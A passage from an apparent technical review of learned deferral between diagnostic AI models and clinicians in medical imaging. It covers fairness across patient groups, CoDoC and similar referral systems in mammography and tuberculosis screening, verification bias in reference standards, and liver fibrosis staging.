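Some exploration is unavoidable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which the model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown and must be estimated from expert labels. Over $T$ cases, any efficient learner must collect a number of expert labels that grows in proportion to $\log T$, even at confidence levels where the best rule would never defer. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand cases and a million, so the share of cases used for exploration can become tiny. But this result applies to accuracies that stay fixed, and a reader whose accuracy may change at any time needs checking for as long as the system is in use.

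The patients whose films are used to check Dr A's accuracy bear the risk, while later patients get most of the benefit. A hospital could avoid this by testing her on archived films with known answers, as Tailor and colleagues propose for new readers, or by having her read some films but still using the model's answers. Either would take time that deferral is supposed to save. The second also becomes difficult if she reports a tumour that the model missed, because the hospital could not then ignore her report.

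## Deferral and unequal errors across patient groups

A reader's accuracy can depend on the patient as well as the time of day. Suppose Dr A reads films from one group of patients less accurately than films from another. The deferral rule determines how many patients in each group depend on her reading. The earlier formula for system accuracy applies within each group, so two groups can differ in accuracy because of the model, the expert or the share of films deferred.

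### A higher average and a wider gap

In this invented example, a hospital reads 1,000 films from each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone is right on | 880 of 1,000 | 840 of 1,000 |
| Model is right on films it keeps | 760 of 800 | 570 of 600 |
| Model would be right on deferred films | 120 of 200 | 270 of 400 |
| Expert is right on deferred films | 180 of 200 | 280 of 400 |
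| Whole system is right on | 940 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |

Deferral raises average accuracy from 86% to 89.5%. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 4 to 9 percentage points because the rule defers twice as many films from group 2 as from group 1, and the expert is less accurate on group 2. If she were right on 90% of the deferred films in both groups, the gap would shrink to one point. If she were right on only 65% in group 2, that group would do worse than with the model alone (830 correct against 840), while average accuracy would still rise to 88.5%.

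The deferral rule can also create a gap by itself. Suppose the model is right on 880 films in each group, the rule defers 200 films from each, and the expert is right on 90% of those. In group 1, the model would have been right on only 120 of the deferred films, so the system is right on 940 films overall. In group 2, the model has high confidence in most of its mistakes, so the rule doesn't defer them. The model would have been right on 170 of the films the rule does defer, and the system is right on only 890 overall.

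### Underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard network on each of three public collections (CheXpert, the NIH collection and MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital) and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels "no finding".

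On the Boston films, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. CheXpert and the pooled collection also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but its test set contained few people over 80.

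Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model tended to label these patients healthy, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error. However, a model can also do this because disease is less common in a group. The study used one cut-off for everyone, and a network that detects from an X-ray that a patient is young may lower its estimate of disease because younger patients are less often ill.

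When a disease is less common in one patient group than in another, a model can miss a larger share of that group's ill patients and still be right more often when it reports "no finding". In an invented example, 30% of younger patients are ill, and the model misses 30% of those and clears 90% of the healthy. Among older patients, 70% are ill, and the model misses 15% of those and clears 75% of the healthy. The underdiagnosis rate is twice as high in the younger group, but a "no finding" verdict is wrong for 12.5% of the younger patients who receive one and 32% of the older. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found such a reversal in their data, with "no finding" more reliable for women and younger people. They argue that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, because a patient wrongly called healthy misses out on treatment however rare the disease is in her group.

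Two replies in 2022 questioned the evidence, and the data are open to both objections. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) pointed to possible bias in the datasets. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) raised confounding, meaning that another difference between the groups may explain the gap.

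Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists' reports used to produce the labels may already contain the bias under study. Suppose radiologists overlook disease in 20 of every 100 ill patients in one group and 10 of every 100 in another. A model that copies these radiologists exactly has a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero in both groups. The measured gap can therefore be too small. It could also be too large if the software that extracted the labels made more errors on one group's reports.

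Confounding is a particular concern when comparing insurance groups. The researchers left out patients with Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, because age affected the comparison so strongly. Medicaid patients are younger on average, so part of their higher rate may be due to age. The Boston hospital also recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 films lack this information.

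Newer models show similar patterns. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images paired with text. On the Boston films, the model's underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Clinicians' unequal errors

There is less direct evidence on clinicians who read images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite a study in which doctors left chronic obstructive pulmonary disease undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in white ones. That finding concerns diagnosis in general and may have little to do with how anyone read an image. The large chest X-ray collections cannot provide the missing evidence, because patients whose disease the radiologist overlooked are recorded in them as healthy.

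For some groups, there is a physical reason to expect a difference in error rates. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and it is more common in younger women, so even a careful radiologist will probably miss a larger share of cancers in this group. To measure the difference for a particular radiologist, a hospital would need biopsies and follow-up for enough women in each age group. None of the deferral experiments described below measured such a difference in clinicians. The difference matters more in a closed pipeline, because training on the experts' own decisions does not reduce it on average.

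### When a confident model abstains

Many deferral rules send an expert the films the model is least confident about. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested what this does to the cases the model keeps. Four of its five datasets were not medical: celebrity photographs, bird photographs, online comments and sentence pairs. The fifth had 156,848 chest X-rays from CheXpert, which the model classified by whether they showed pleural effusion.

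The researchers grouped the X-rays by whether the patient had an effusion and whether the film showed a support device. Doctors often treat effusions with a chest tube, so a model may learn to use the tube as a sign of effusion. It then tends to miss effusions in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be untreated.

As the model abstained on more cases, its average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group rose less or fell. On the sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The worst group's accuracy fell on the celebrity photographs, and on the chest X-rays it rose a little and then fell.

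Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence, made positive if its answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero and leaves the confident answers, both right and wrong. The table shows the effect of abstaining whenever confidence is below 1, for three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

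| Average margin in group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on kept cases | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 62% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 62% |

The third group gets worse because most of the model's confident answers for that group are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves of this general kind, abstaining helps a group if the model's accuracy on that group starts at 50% or higher, and harms the group otherwise.

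The gap between the first two groups narrows from 24 to 17 points, but Jones and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They keep the total numbers of right and wrong answers the same but spread them over the groups without regard to membership. If the first two groups are equally large, the second would then reach 88% instead of 82%. Confidence-based abstention did worse for the worst-performing group than this even-handed rule on all five datasets.

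These accuracies leave out the deferred patients. In the invented example, a clinician reads 62% of the second group's films, so that group's outcome depends mostly on her. The chest X-ray groups are unusual because they are defined by disease. Accuracy among patients with an effusion and no device is the share of effusions the model finds, which can easily be below half. Groups defined by age or sex also include many healthy patients, so a smaller gain seems more likely for them than a loss.

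One remedy is to train the model to minimise its average loss on the group on which it currently performs worst. This narrowed the performance gap between groups before any abstention, and performance then improved for every group as the model abstained. The training requires group labels.

### Adding fairness to the deferral rule

Madras and colleagues built fairness into the deferral loss itself. Let $r_g$ be the share of positive cases in group $g$ that the whole system misses, and $s_g$ the share of negative cases in which it raises a false alarm. They add a penalty to the loss,

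$$\alpha_{\text{fair}}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|r_1-r_2| + |s_1-s_2|\big),$$

where $\alpha_{\text{fair}}$ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. If the system misses 20% of positives in one group and 10% in the other, and raises false alarms in 5% and 9% of negatives, the term in brackets is 0.14 and half of it is 0.07. The rates cover the expert's decisions as well as the model's, so deferring to an expert who is biased against one group raises the penalty.

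The experiments compared groups by race in criminal records and by age, above or below 70, in health insurance records. One test used a simulated decision-maker that was strongly biased because its training reversed the sign of the penalty on unequal errors, and so rewarded them. Learned deferral reached better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a reject option. It deferred different shares of the two groups to offset the bias, and adjusted how much it deferred overall.

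In the test described earlier, where the expert was unreliable for some people, the researchers also measured accuracy in four subgroups. The deferral systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy in their worst subgroup. There was no trade-off between the two, probably because avoiding deferral where the expert is unreliable improves both.

However, a system can lower the penalty by making more mistakes in the group it serves better. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise the same concern about equalising error rates after training, and doubt that it is ethical to worsen diagnosis for some patients to match that of others.

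Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, extended the problem to many experts with different biases. Their rule weights the experts and the classifier, as in their later work on closed pipelines. The "balanced" version minimises $L_1+L_2$, the sum of the system's losses in the two groups, and the "minimax" version minimises the larger of the two. Given the loss pairs (0.10, 0.30) and (0.22, 0.24), the balanced version selects the first and the minimax version the second. Keswani and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the best minimax solution never has a larger gap in loss between the groups than the best solution without a fairness goal.

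Two experiments tested this on Twitter posts that might be offensive, grouped by dialect as African-American English or other. One used 20 simulated experts, 15 of them less accurate on African-American English. The other used 170 crowdworkers, who labelled 1,471 posts. The table gives accuracy and the gap between dialects in percentage points.

| Method | Simulated experts: accuracy | Gap | Real people: accuracy | Gap |
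|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 10 | 78% | 4 |
| No fairness goal | 92% | 8 | 85% | 4 |
| Balanced | 94% | 6 | 84% | 6 |
| Minimax | 98% | 1 | 85% | 4 |

Minimax training nearly closed the gap when the experts were simulated, but made no difference with real people. Of the crowdworkers, 75 were more accurate on African-American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 were more accurate on the other dialects, by 8.5 points. But each had labelled only 50 to 100 posts, which gave the system little data for learning these differences. When the system could consult only some of the crowdworkers on each post, it needed about 60 of them to match or beat the classifier reliably, far more readers than any radiology department could assign to a film.

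It is also unclear whether the classifier in the simulation does better on African-American English or on other dialects. The results give it 96% on African-American English and 86% on the others, but a later passage gives 84% and 91%. The dialect names may be swapped in one of the two places.

### PecMan and the FairHAI benchmark

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, brought group fairness and deferral together on medical images. They introduced a system, PecMan, and a benchmark for testing such systems, FairHAI. Training PecMan takes three steps:

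1. Train one network on all patients, with extra weight on difficult images and on groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern.
2. Freeze that network and add a separate final layer for each group, trained only on that group's images. With two groups, this gives two specialised models.
3. Train a *gating* network to weight each specialised model and the clinician for every image, and another network to combine the weighted answers into a diagnosis.

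In use, PecMan rounds each weight to 0 or 1, so an image may go to one model, both models, the clinician or some combination. To limit the clinicians' workload, training requires

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} g_j(x_i) \;\ge\; \varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $g_j(x_i)$ is the weight of specialised model $j$ on image $x_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of cases the models should handle. As printed, this guarantees that the models are used but does not cap the clinician's share, because the weights need not add up to 1. One skin image in the paper has weights of 0.73 and 0.82 for the two models and 0.57 for the clinician, so all three contribute. On the skin images, the share of cases sent to clinicians nevertheless followed the chosen limit.

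FairHAI measures the whole system's AUC at every level of coverage and computes the area under the curve of AUC against coverage. It repeats this with an adjusted AUC that is lower when the groups' AUCs differ. The table gives the adjusted area and the attribute that defines the two groups. FairDi is a fairness method without deferral, and Fair L2D is a version of Madras and colleagues' method.

| Method | Skin images (sex) | Mammograms (age) | CheXpert (sex) | MIMIC-CXR (race) |
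|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.5 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| FairDi | 95.6 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| Fair L2D | 93.6 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| LECODU | 94.4 | 88.6 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| PecMan | 97.2 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 92.2 |

PecMan scored highest on all four datasets, but it did not always have the smallest gaps between groups. Subtracting the adjusted area from the unadjusted one shows how much each method lost to these gaps. On MIMIC-CXR, PecMan lost 0.8 points and LECODU 0.2. On the skin images, they lost 0.4 and 0.2, and on the mammograms 3.2 and 3.5. PecMan's lead therefore comes mainly from higher accuracy for everyone. The measure may also contain a mistake, since a penalty for unequal groups should never raise a score, yet the adjustment raised the ordinary classifier's score on CheXpert from 91.2 to 91.6.

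Part of PecMan's lead comes from combining the models' predictions with the clinician's. Even when a clinician saw every case, this combination scored higher than the clinician alone.

### What the simulated clinicians leave out

All the clinicians in FairHAI are simulated. They are right on 98% of skin images and 95% of chest X-rays, whatever the patient's sex or race. Their accuracy depends on the group only in the mammography data, where it is 92% for women aged 55 or under and 98% for older women. In every dataset, they err on randomly chosen images within each group. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simplification for controlled comparison and do not claim that real clinicians err this way.

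The simplification favours deferral. If an expert is equally accurate in both groups, sending her a random half of the films halves the model's accuracy gap between the groups, even without a fairness method. More human involvement therefore narrows the gap by design on three of the four datasets. The simulated clinician is also as accurate on hard films as on any others, so she can correct errors on the films that are hardest for the model, where real readers tend to be less accurate too.

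The chest X-ray labels come from radiologists' reports, so the benchmark also cannot detect disease that radiologists missed more often in one group.

Better routing alone may not close the gap in error between patient groups. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on this gap that has two parts. The first is the error the system adds by choosing the wrong decision-maker, and the second is the difference between groups when every image goes to the best available one. If neither the model nor any clinician reads one group's images well, the second part remains even with perfect routing.

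### Whether fair deferral needs group information

PecMan and the method of Keswani and colleagues can both be used without information about a new patient's group. This helps hospitals, because race is often missing from records and some patients prefer not to disclose it. Some fairness methods do need this information. For example, one version of Madras and colleagues' method has a separate pair of cut-offs for each group, so it requires the patient's group to select the right pair.

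A deferral rule may infer a patient's group even when the group is not an input. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which networks predicted patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, including chest CT, even when the images were too degraded for a person to recognise as medical. On skin images at 50% coverage, PecMan sent about 35% of cases to the model for the patient's own sex and 15% to the other model, so its choices were related to sex although sex was not an input.

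If the image does not reveal the patient's group, a deferral rule based on the image alone has to average over groups, which can harm the smaller one. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of some kind of film in group 1 and 60% in group 2, and the model is right on 78% in both. If three quarters of the patients belong to group 1, the expert's average accuracy is 82.5%, higher than the model's, so the rule defers all of these films to her. Group 2 then gets 60% accuracy when it could have had 78%. A rule that also took the group as an input would leave group 2's films to the model.

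These methods need group labels during training but not at deployment. PecMan uses the labels to build its specialised models, and Keswani and colleagues need them to calculate a loss for each group.

To audit a deferral rule after deployment, a hospital has to know, for each patient group, how many films the rule deferred, how accurate the model was on the rest and how accurate the clinicians were on the deferred ones. It needs a reference standard that does not depend on the same readers, and it has to follow up some of the films the model cleared, since no clinician will read them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call for such checks before approval and after deployment.

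To distinguish a sensitivity of 90% in one patient group from 85% in another, an auditor needs about 350 patients with the disease in each group, which makes the difference twice its standard error. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means about 17,500 patients per group. Groups defined by a combination of traits, such as older Black women, need their own samples, and many hospitals will have too few such patients.

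The way patient groups are defined can also change how much bias an audit finds. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports that an international team named demographic definitions as one of three sources of error in measuring bias, along with the datasets and the statistics. FairHAI divides patients only into men and women, white and non-white, or 55 and under and over 55. An audit with the same categories could find equal accuracy for white and non-white patients even if accuracy was below average for Black patients and above average for Asian patients.

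## Deferral tested on clinicians' recorded readings

Many of the experts in the experiments so far were simulated. Hospital archives allow a more realistic test. For each past patient, researchers need the score a model gives the image, the reading a clinician recorded at the time, and the outcome, such as a biopsy result. They fit a deferral rule on some patients and apply it to the rest. If the rule keeps a case, the model's answer counts as the diagnosis. If it defers the case, the clinician's old reading counts. (The earlier tests on colon slides and NIH chest X-rays also used recorded readings, but there the readers had helped to set the reference standard.)

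Clinicians may have misread the same films as the model, whereas most simulated experts share the model's errors only by chance. Testing deferral on clinicians' recorded readings therefore shows how little a hospital gains by deferring films that both the model and the clinician misread.

Recorded readings cannot show how clinicians behave once deferral is in use, because the clinicians read each image among many normal ones and were not told that a model was uncertain about it. Sometimes the archive also lacks a reading that the new workflow would need. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, simulated the missing arbitration readings for some mammograms, using the accuracy of the real arbitrators.

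### How CoDoC divides the scores

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) adds a deferral rule to a finished diagnostic model that the hospital cannot alter. A team largely from Google and DeepMind described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues). For each training patient, CoDoC needs only the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's yes-or-no reading, and the correct answer. It never uses the image. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it typically needs a few hundred examples.

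The method has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off $\theta$. The model calls every score above it positive.
2. For each score $z$, work out what would change if the clinician decided instead. Only cases on which she and the model disagree can change.
3. Weigh the gains against the losses, using a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity counts against specificity.
4. Defer every score at which the gains are at least as large as the losses.

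Above the cut-off, deferral helps when the clinician rejects a false alarm and harms when she rejects a real case. The balance, which the preprint calls the advantage, is

$$A(z) = (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\text{ she says no} \mid \text{healthy}) - \lambda\,P(z,\text{ she says no} \mid \text{ill}).$$

Below the cut-off, deferral helps when she finds disease that the model missed:

$$A(z) = \lambda\,P(z,\text{ she says yes} \mid \text{ill}) - (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\text{ she says yes} \mid \text{healthy}).$$

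Suppose an archive holds 200 ill and 2,000 healthy patients, and a narrow range of scores just above the cut-off contains 10 of the ill and 200 of the healthy. The clinician said no to 2 of the 10 and 150 of the 200. Deferring to the clinician in this range would lower sensitivity by 1 percentage point and raise specificity by 7.5 points. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weighted gain in specificity exceeds the weighted loss in sensitivity, so CoDoC defers. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the gain is slightly smaller than the loss (0.75 against 0.9), so CoDoC uses the model's result.

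Tuning two cut-offs directly is simpler, but the choice can be arbitrary when the archive contains few ill patients, because many pairs do equally well. CoDoC instead smooths the distributions of scores, so that the advantage changes sign at definite scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on large datasets, but smoothing did better on a small one with only 26 cancers for tuning.

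### CoDoC in breast screening

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram. The second can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may arbitrate.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
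| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023), reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. The preprint's specificities imply a somewhat smaller drop, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, or about 200 fewer false positives in this test. Reads per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

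The setting that favours sensitivity is harder to judge. It found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms. The preprint calls its specificity "non-inferior", but the test allowed specificity to fall by up to 5 percentage points, and a fall that large would more than double the false alarms of double reading. The preprint also claims that CoDoC with only the first reader was more accurate than double reading and required 15% of one reader's workload. By the figures above, this version had slightly higher specificity than double reading but would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

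Two US tests gave similar results. At a community screening centre whose patients the model had not trained on, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 50.0% and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%. Those radiologists had three-dimensional images as well as the mammograms. At NYU Langone Health, with a different model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and halved the number of reads. Only about 30 of the 7,074 test exams there counted as cancer, and the radiologists and CoDoC each detected 29 of them.

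In the UK test, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose readings had not been used in tuning, which is somewhat reassuring for a hospital with changing staff. It helped less with women over 70, for whom the model was much less specific than the first reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without using their age, but it still did no better than the first reader alone.

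### When deferral has nothing to gain

The tuberculosis experiment used chest X-rays of 23,954 people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Half of the X-rays were used for training. The task was to decide who should have Xpert, a sputum test that detects the bacteria's genes. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems read the X-rays. The radiologists' sensitivity was 89.4% and their specificity was 62.4%.

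| AI system | Alone: sensitivity | Alone: specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity | With CoDoC: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

CoDoC significantly improved the first three systems, with a radiologist reading one of every three or four films. Systems 4 and 5 also appear to have gained specificity, but they lost a percentage point or more of sensitivity. Raising a model's cut-off can produce the same kind of trade-off without a radiologist, and Dvijotham and colleagues do not count it as an improvement.

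They then tested whether a better rule could have helped. They allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted it directly to the test patients to give it every advantage. For systems 4 and 5, even this rule did barely better than the model alone. They conclude in the preprint's summary that "no deferral strategy" could have significantly improved results, but the experiment covers only strategies that use the model's score.

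A rule that also used the image might do better. Suppose that, among films with similar scores, Dr A and the model disagree on 20. She is right on 9 and the model on 11, so deferring all 20 to her adds two errors compared with using the model alone. If ten of the 20 show faint patches and she is right on 8 of those, a rule that detected the patches would defer only those ten and avoid six errors.

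No deferral rule can help if the clinician makes all the same mistakes as the model or is less accurate than it on every recognisable kind of film. This is more likely when the model is accurate, but CoDoC improved system 1 even though that system was better than the radiologists on both measures. A hospital can run the same best-case test on its own archive before it pays for a deferral system. If the test shows no gain, radiologists who check the model's doubtful cases will probably catch few of its errors.

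### Referral in German breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a similar design with two fixed thresholds. The model classifies a mammogram as normal if its score is below the lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist reads everything in between. The Berlin company Vara funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

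The data came from about 1.2 million mammography exams at eight German screening sites. Six sites supplied data to train the model and set the thresholds. The table gives results for the other two, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, weighted to match the mix of cases in ordinary screening. The radiologists' figures are averages over the two independent readings of each exam, made before any consensus meeting.

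| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, fewest exams to read | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model had lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist, but the model and radiologist combined did better than either alone. The system used the model's answers only on exams with extreme scores, where the model's AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on all exams. In the main setting, flagging exams that scored above the upper threshold caught cancers that one of the two readers had missed. Leibig and colleagues report similar gains on new exams from the original six sites, where sensitivity rose by 4.0 points and specificity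 by 0.5.

These results assume that radiologists accept all of the model's decisions. In the product that Leibig and colleagues envisage, radiologists would see a prefilled normal report or a warning and could overrule either. They might fix some of the model's mistakes but also dismiss correct warnings.

### Who decides which patients had cancer

A single German radiologist appears far more sensitive than a single British one, at 87% against 63%. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two studies counted cancers. The UK data include every cancer found within 39 months. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers found by screening, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. If both readers missed a tumour and it was found later, the woman is in neither the cancer group nor the normal group. Their study therefore cannot show how often the model would have found or cleared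 cancers that both readers missed.

This is a form of *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the test that establishes the truth and the reading under study helps decide which ones. If Dr A recalls a woman, a biopsy may confirm that she has cancer. If only the model would have recalled her, nobody does a biopsy, and the model's decision counts as a false alarm in the archive.

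In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 women have a cancer that a perfect reader could see. Dr A recalls 70 of these 100 women, and the model flags 75, including 55 whom Dr A also recalls. Together they find 90 of the cancers and miss 10.

| Cancers in the archive | Number | Dr A's sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those Dr A recalled | 70 | 100% | 79% |
| Half of the others as well | 85 | 82% | 76% |
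| All | 100 | 70% | 75% |

The model is more sensitive than Dr A, but she looks better until the follow-up is nearly complete. A deferral rule trained on the first row would treat her as infallible, as happens in a closed pipeline.

The NYU test resembles the first row. An exam counted as cancer only if a biopsy within 120 days was positive, and 13,780 of the 14,148 exams used for training and testing had no biopsy. That may be why the radiologists there seemed to find 29 of about 30 cancers. This labeling distorts specificity much less because cancer is rare. In the invented example, the 20 cancers that only the model flagged would be counted among some 9,900 healthy women, lowering the model's specificity by 0.2 points. CoDoC's reduction in false alarms at NYU is therefore more reliable than the finding that it missed no more cancers than the radiologists.

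Longer follow-up reduces the bias in favour of radiologists. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* acknowledges this bias in its reference standard and adds an analysis that includes cancers found at the next screening round or later. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes UK data in which records of *interval cancers* (those diagnosed between screening rounds) were incomplete for some periods. With incomplete records, a model's sensitivity relative to the first reader ranged across sites from −1.4% to +0.8%. For a period with more complete records, the range was +2.5% to +7.6%.

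Long follow-up has a drawback too. Some cancers found three years later did not exist at the time of the mammogram, and counting them as missed makes every reader's sensitivity look too low. According to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, the mix of cancers in the test data can also bias the comparison, towards the human reader if too many are screen-detected and towards the model if too many are interval or next-round cancers.

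Researchers have to decide what counts as a detection, even when the cancers are the same. The Norwegian study *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reported sensitivity in two ways, once counting every interval cancer as missed and once counting it as detected if the model had selected the earlier mammogram for further review.

Some women have no follow-up. Leibig and colleagues excluded women without a normal follow-up within four and a half years, which may leave out those whose last screening was at 69 or who dropped out of the programme. A 2026 UK study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, substituted similar women who had follow-up for women under 67 who didn't. Because local databases were incomplete, it also added known interval cancers until each screening service's rate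 matched the officially reported one.

The Dhaka data avoid most of these problems because everyone in the analysis had an Xpert test, regardless of how the radiologists or the AI systems read the film. Xpert is less reliable than a full sputum culture, but its errors don't obviously favor either the radiologists or the AI systems. This test has the fairest reference standard of all CoDoC's tests, and it is also the one in which two of the five AI systems gained nothing.

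### Liver fibrosis on CT

In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), Zheng, Ma and colleagues in China and Hong Kong extended CoDoC from yes-or-no questions to the five stages of liver fibrosis, or scarring, which run from S0 (none) to S4 (cirrhosis). They trained one deferral rule for each of three boundaries: S2 or worse, S3 or worse, and S4. A model answer of S2 or S3 lies between two boundaries, so the system accepts it only if neither rule defers.

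All patients had a tissue sample from surgery or a needle biopsy, so having a reference standard did not depend on the radiologist's reading. But the study excludes everyone whose doctors saw no need for either procedure. The radiologists' readings came from routine reports, which did not separate S2 from S3, so two senior radiologists later assigned those patients to one stage or the other.

The table shows how often the radiologist's reading matched the tissue result or came closer to it, which Zheng and colleagues call a positive impact. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from their counts.

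| Test set | Patients | Deferred | Positive impact | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changchun (internal) | 192 | 36 | 23 (64%) | 48–78% |
| Lanzhou | 99 | 26 | 19 (73%) | 54–86% |
| Chengdu | 50 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 30–95% |

A fourth hospital, in Hong Kong, had no radiology reports, so the researchers could not test deferral there. The Chengdu result is almost uninformative, since one different reading would have changed it to 50% or 100%. The Changchun figure does not rule out that deferral helps fewer than half of the patients it affects. A reading that is closer than the model's can still be wrong, as when the model answers S1, the radiologist answers S3 and the tissue shows S4. If the other 13 Changchun readings were all worse than the model's, deferral would have helped a net ten patients out of 192.

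Overall accuracy barely changed. On the Obuchowski index, a version of AUC for ordered stages, the combined system scored 0.92 in Changchun, the model alone 0.90 and the radiologists 0.91. Zheng and colleagues report no significant improvement and suggest that the test sets may have been too small to detect one. However, among the Changchun patients whom the rule assigned to the model, the model scored significantly higher than the radiologists (0.92 versus 0.87). The system's clearest benefit is that radiologists would need to stage only 8% to 26% of patients, depending on the hospital.

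### Newer studies

A Dutch study also found that deferral saved time without improving accuracy. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes work by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 screening exams from Utrecht. They set thresholds on half of the data and tested on the other half. Their system estimated the model's certainty about the most suspicious region of each mammogram and sent uncertain exams to two radiologists.

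The model decided 38% of exams alone. The system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, against 23.9. The model's AUC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 where it was uncertain, so the certainty measure separated easier exams from harder ones. The data included 34 interval cancers as well as 332 found by screening, which makes the count fairer than one limited to cancers found by screening. The model alone would have made about 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

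*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of combining AI and radiologists in ultrasound screening for liver cancer. The best one sent radiologists the images in which the AI had found no lesion or had classified the findings as not needing recall, rather than those with uncertain scores. It cut their workload by 54.5% without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. Radiologists can catch disease the AI missed under this arrangement, but they don't check its false alarms.

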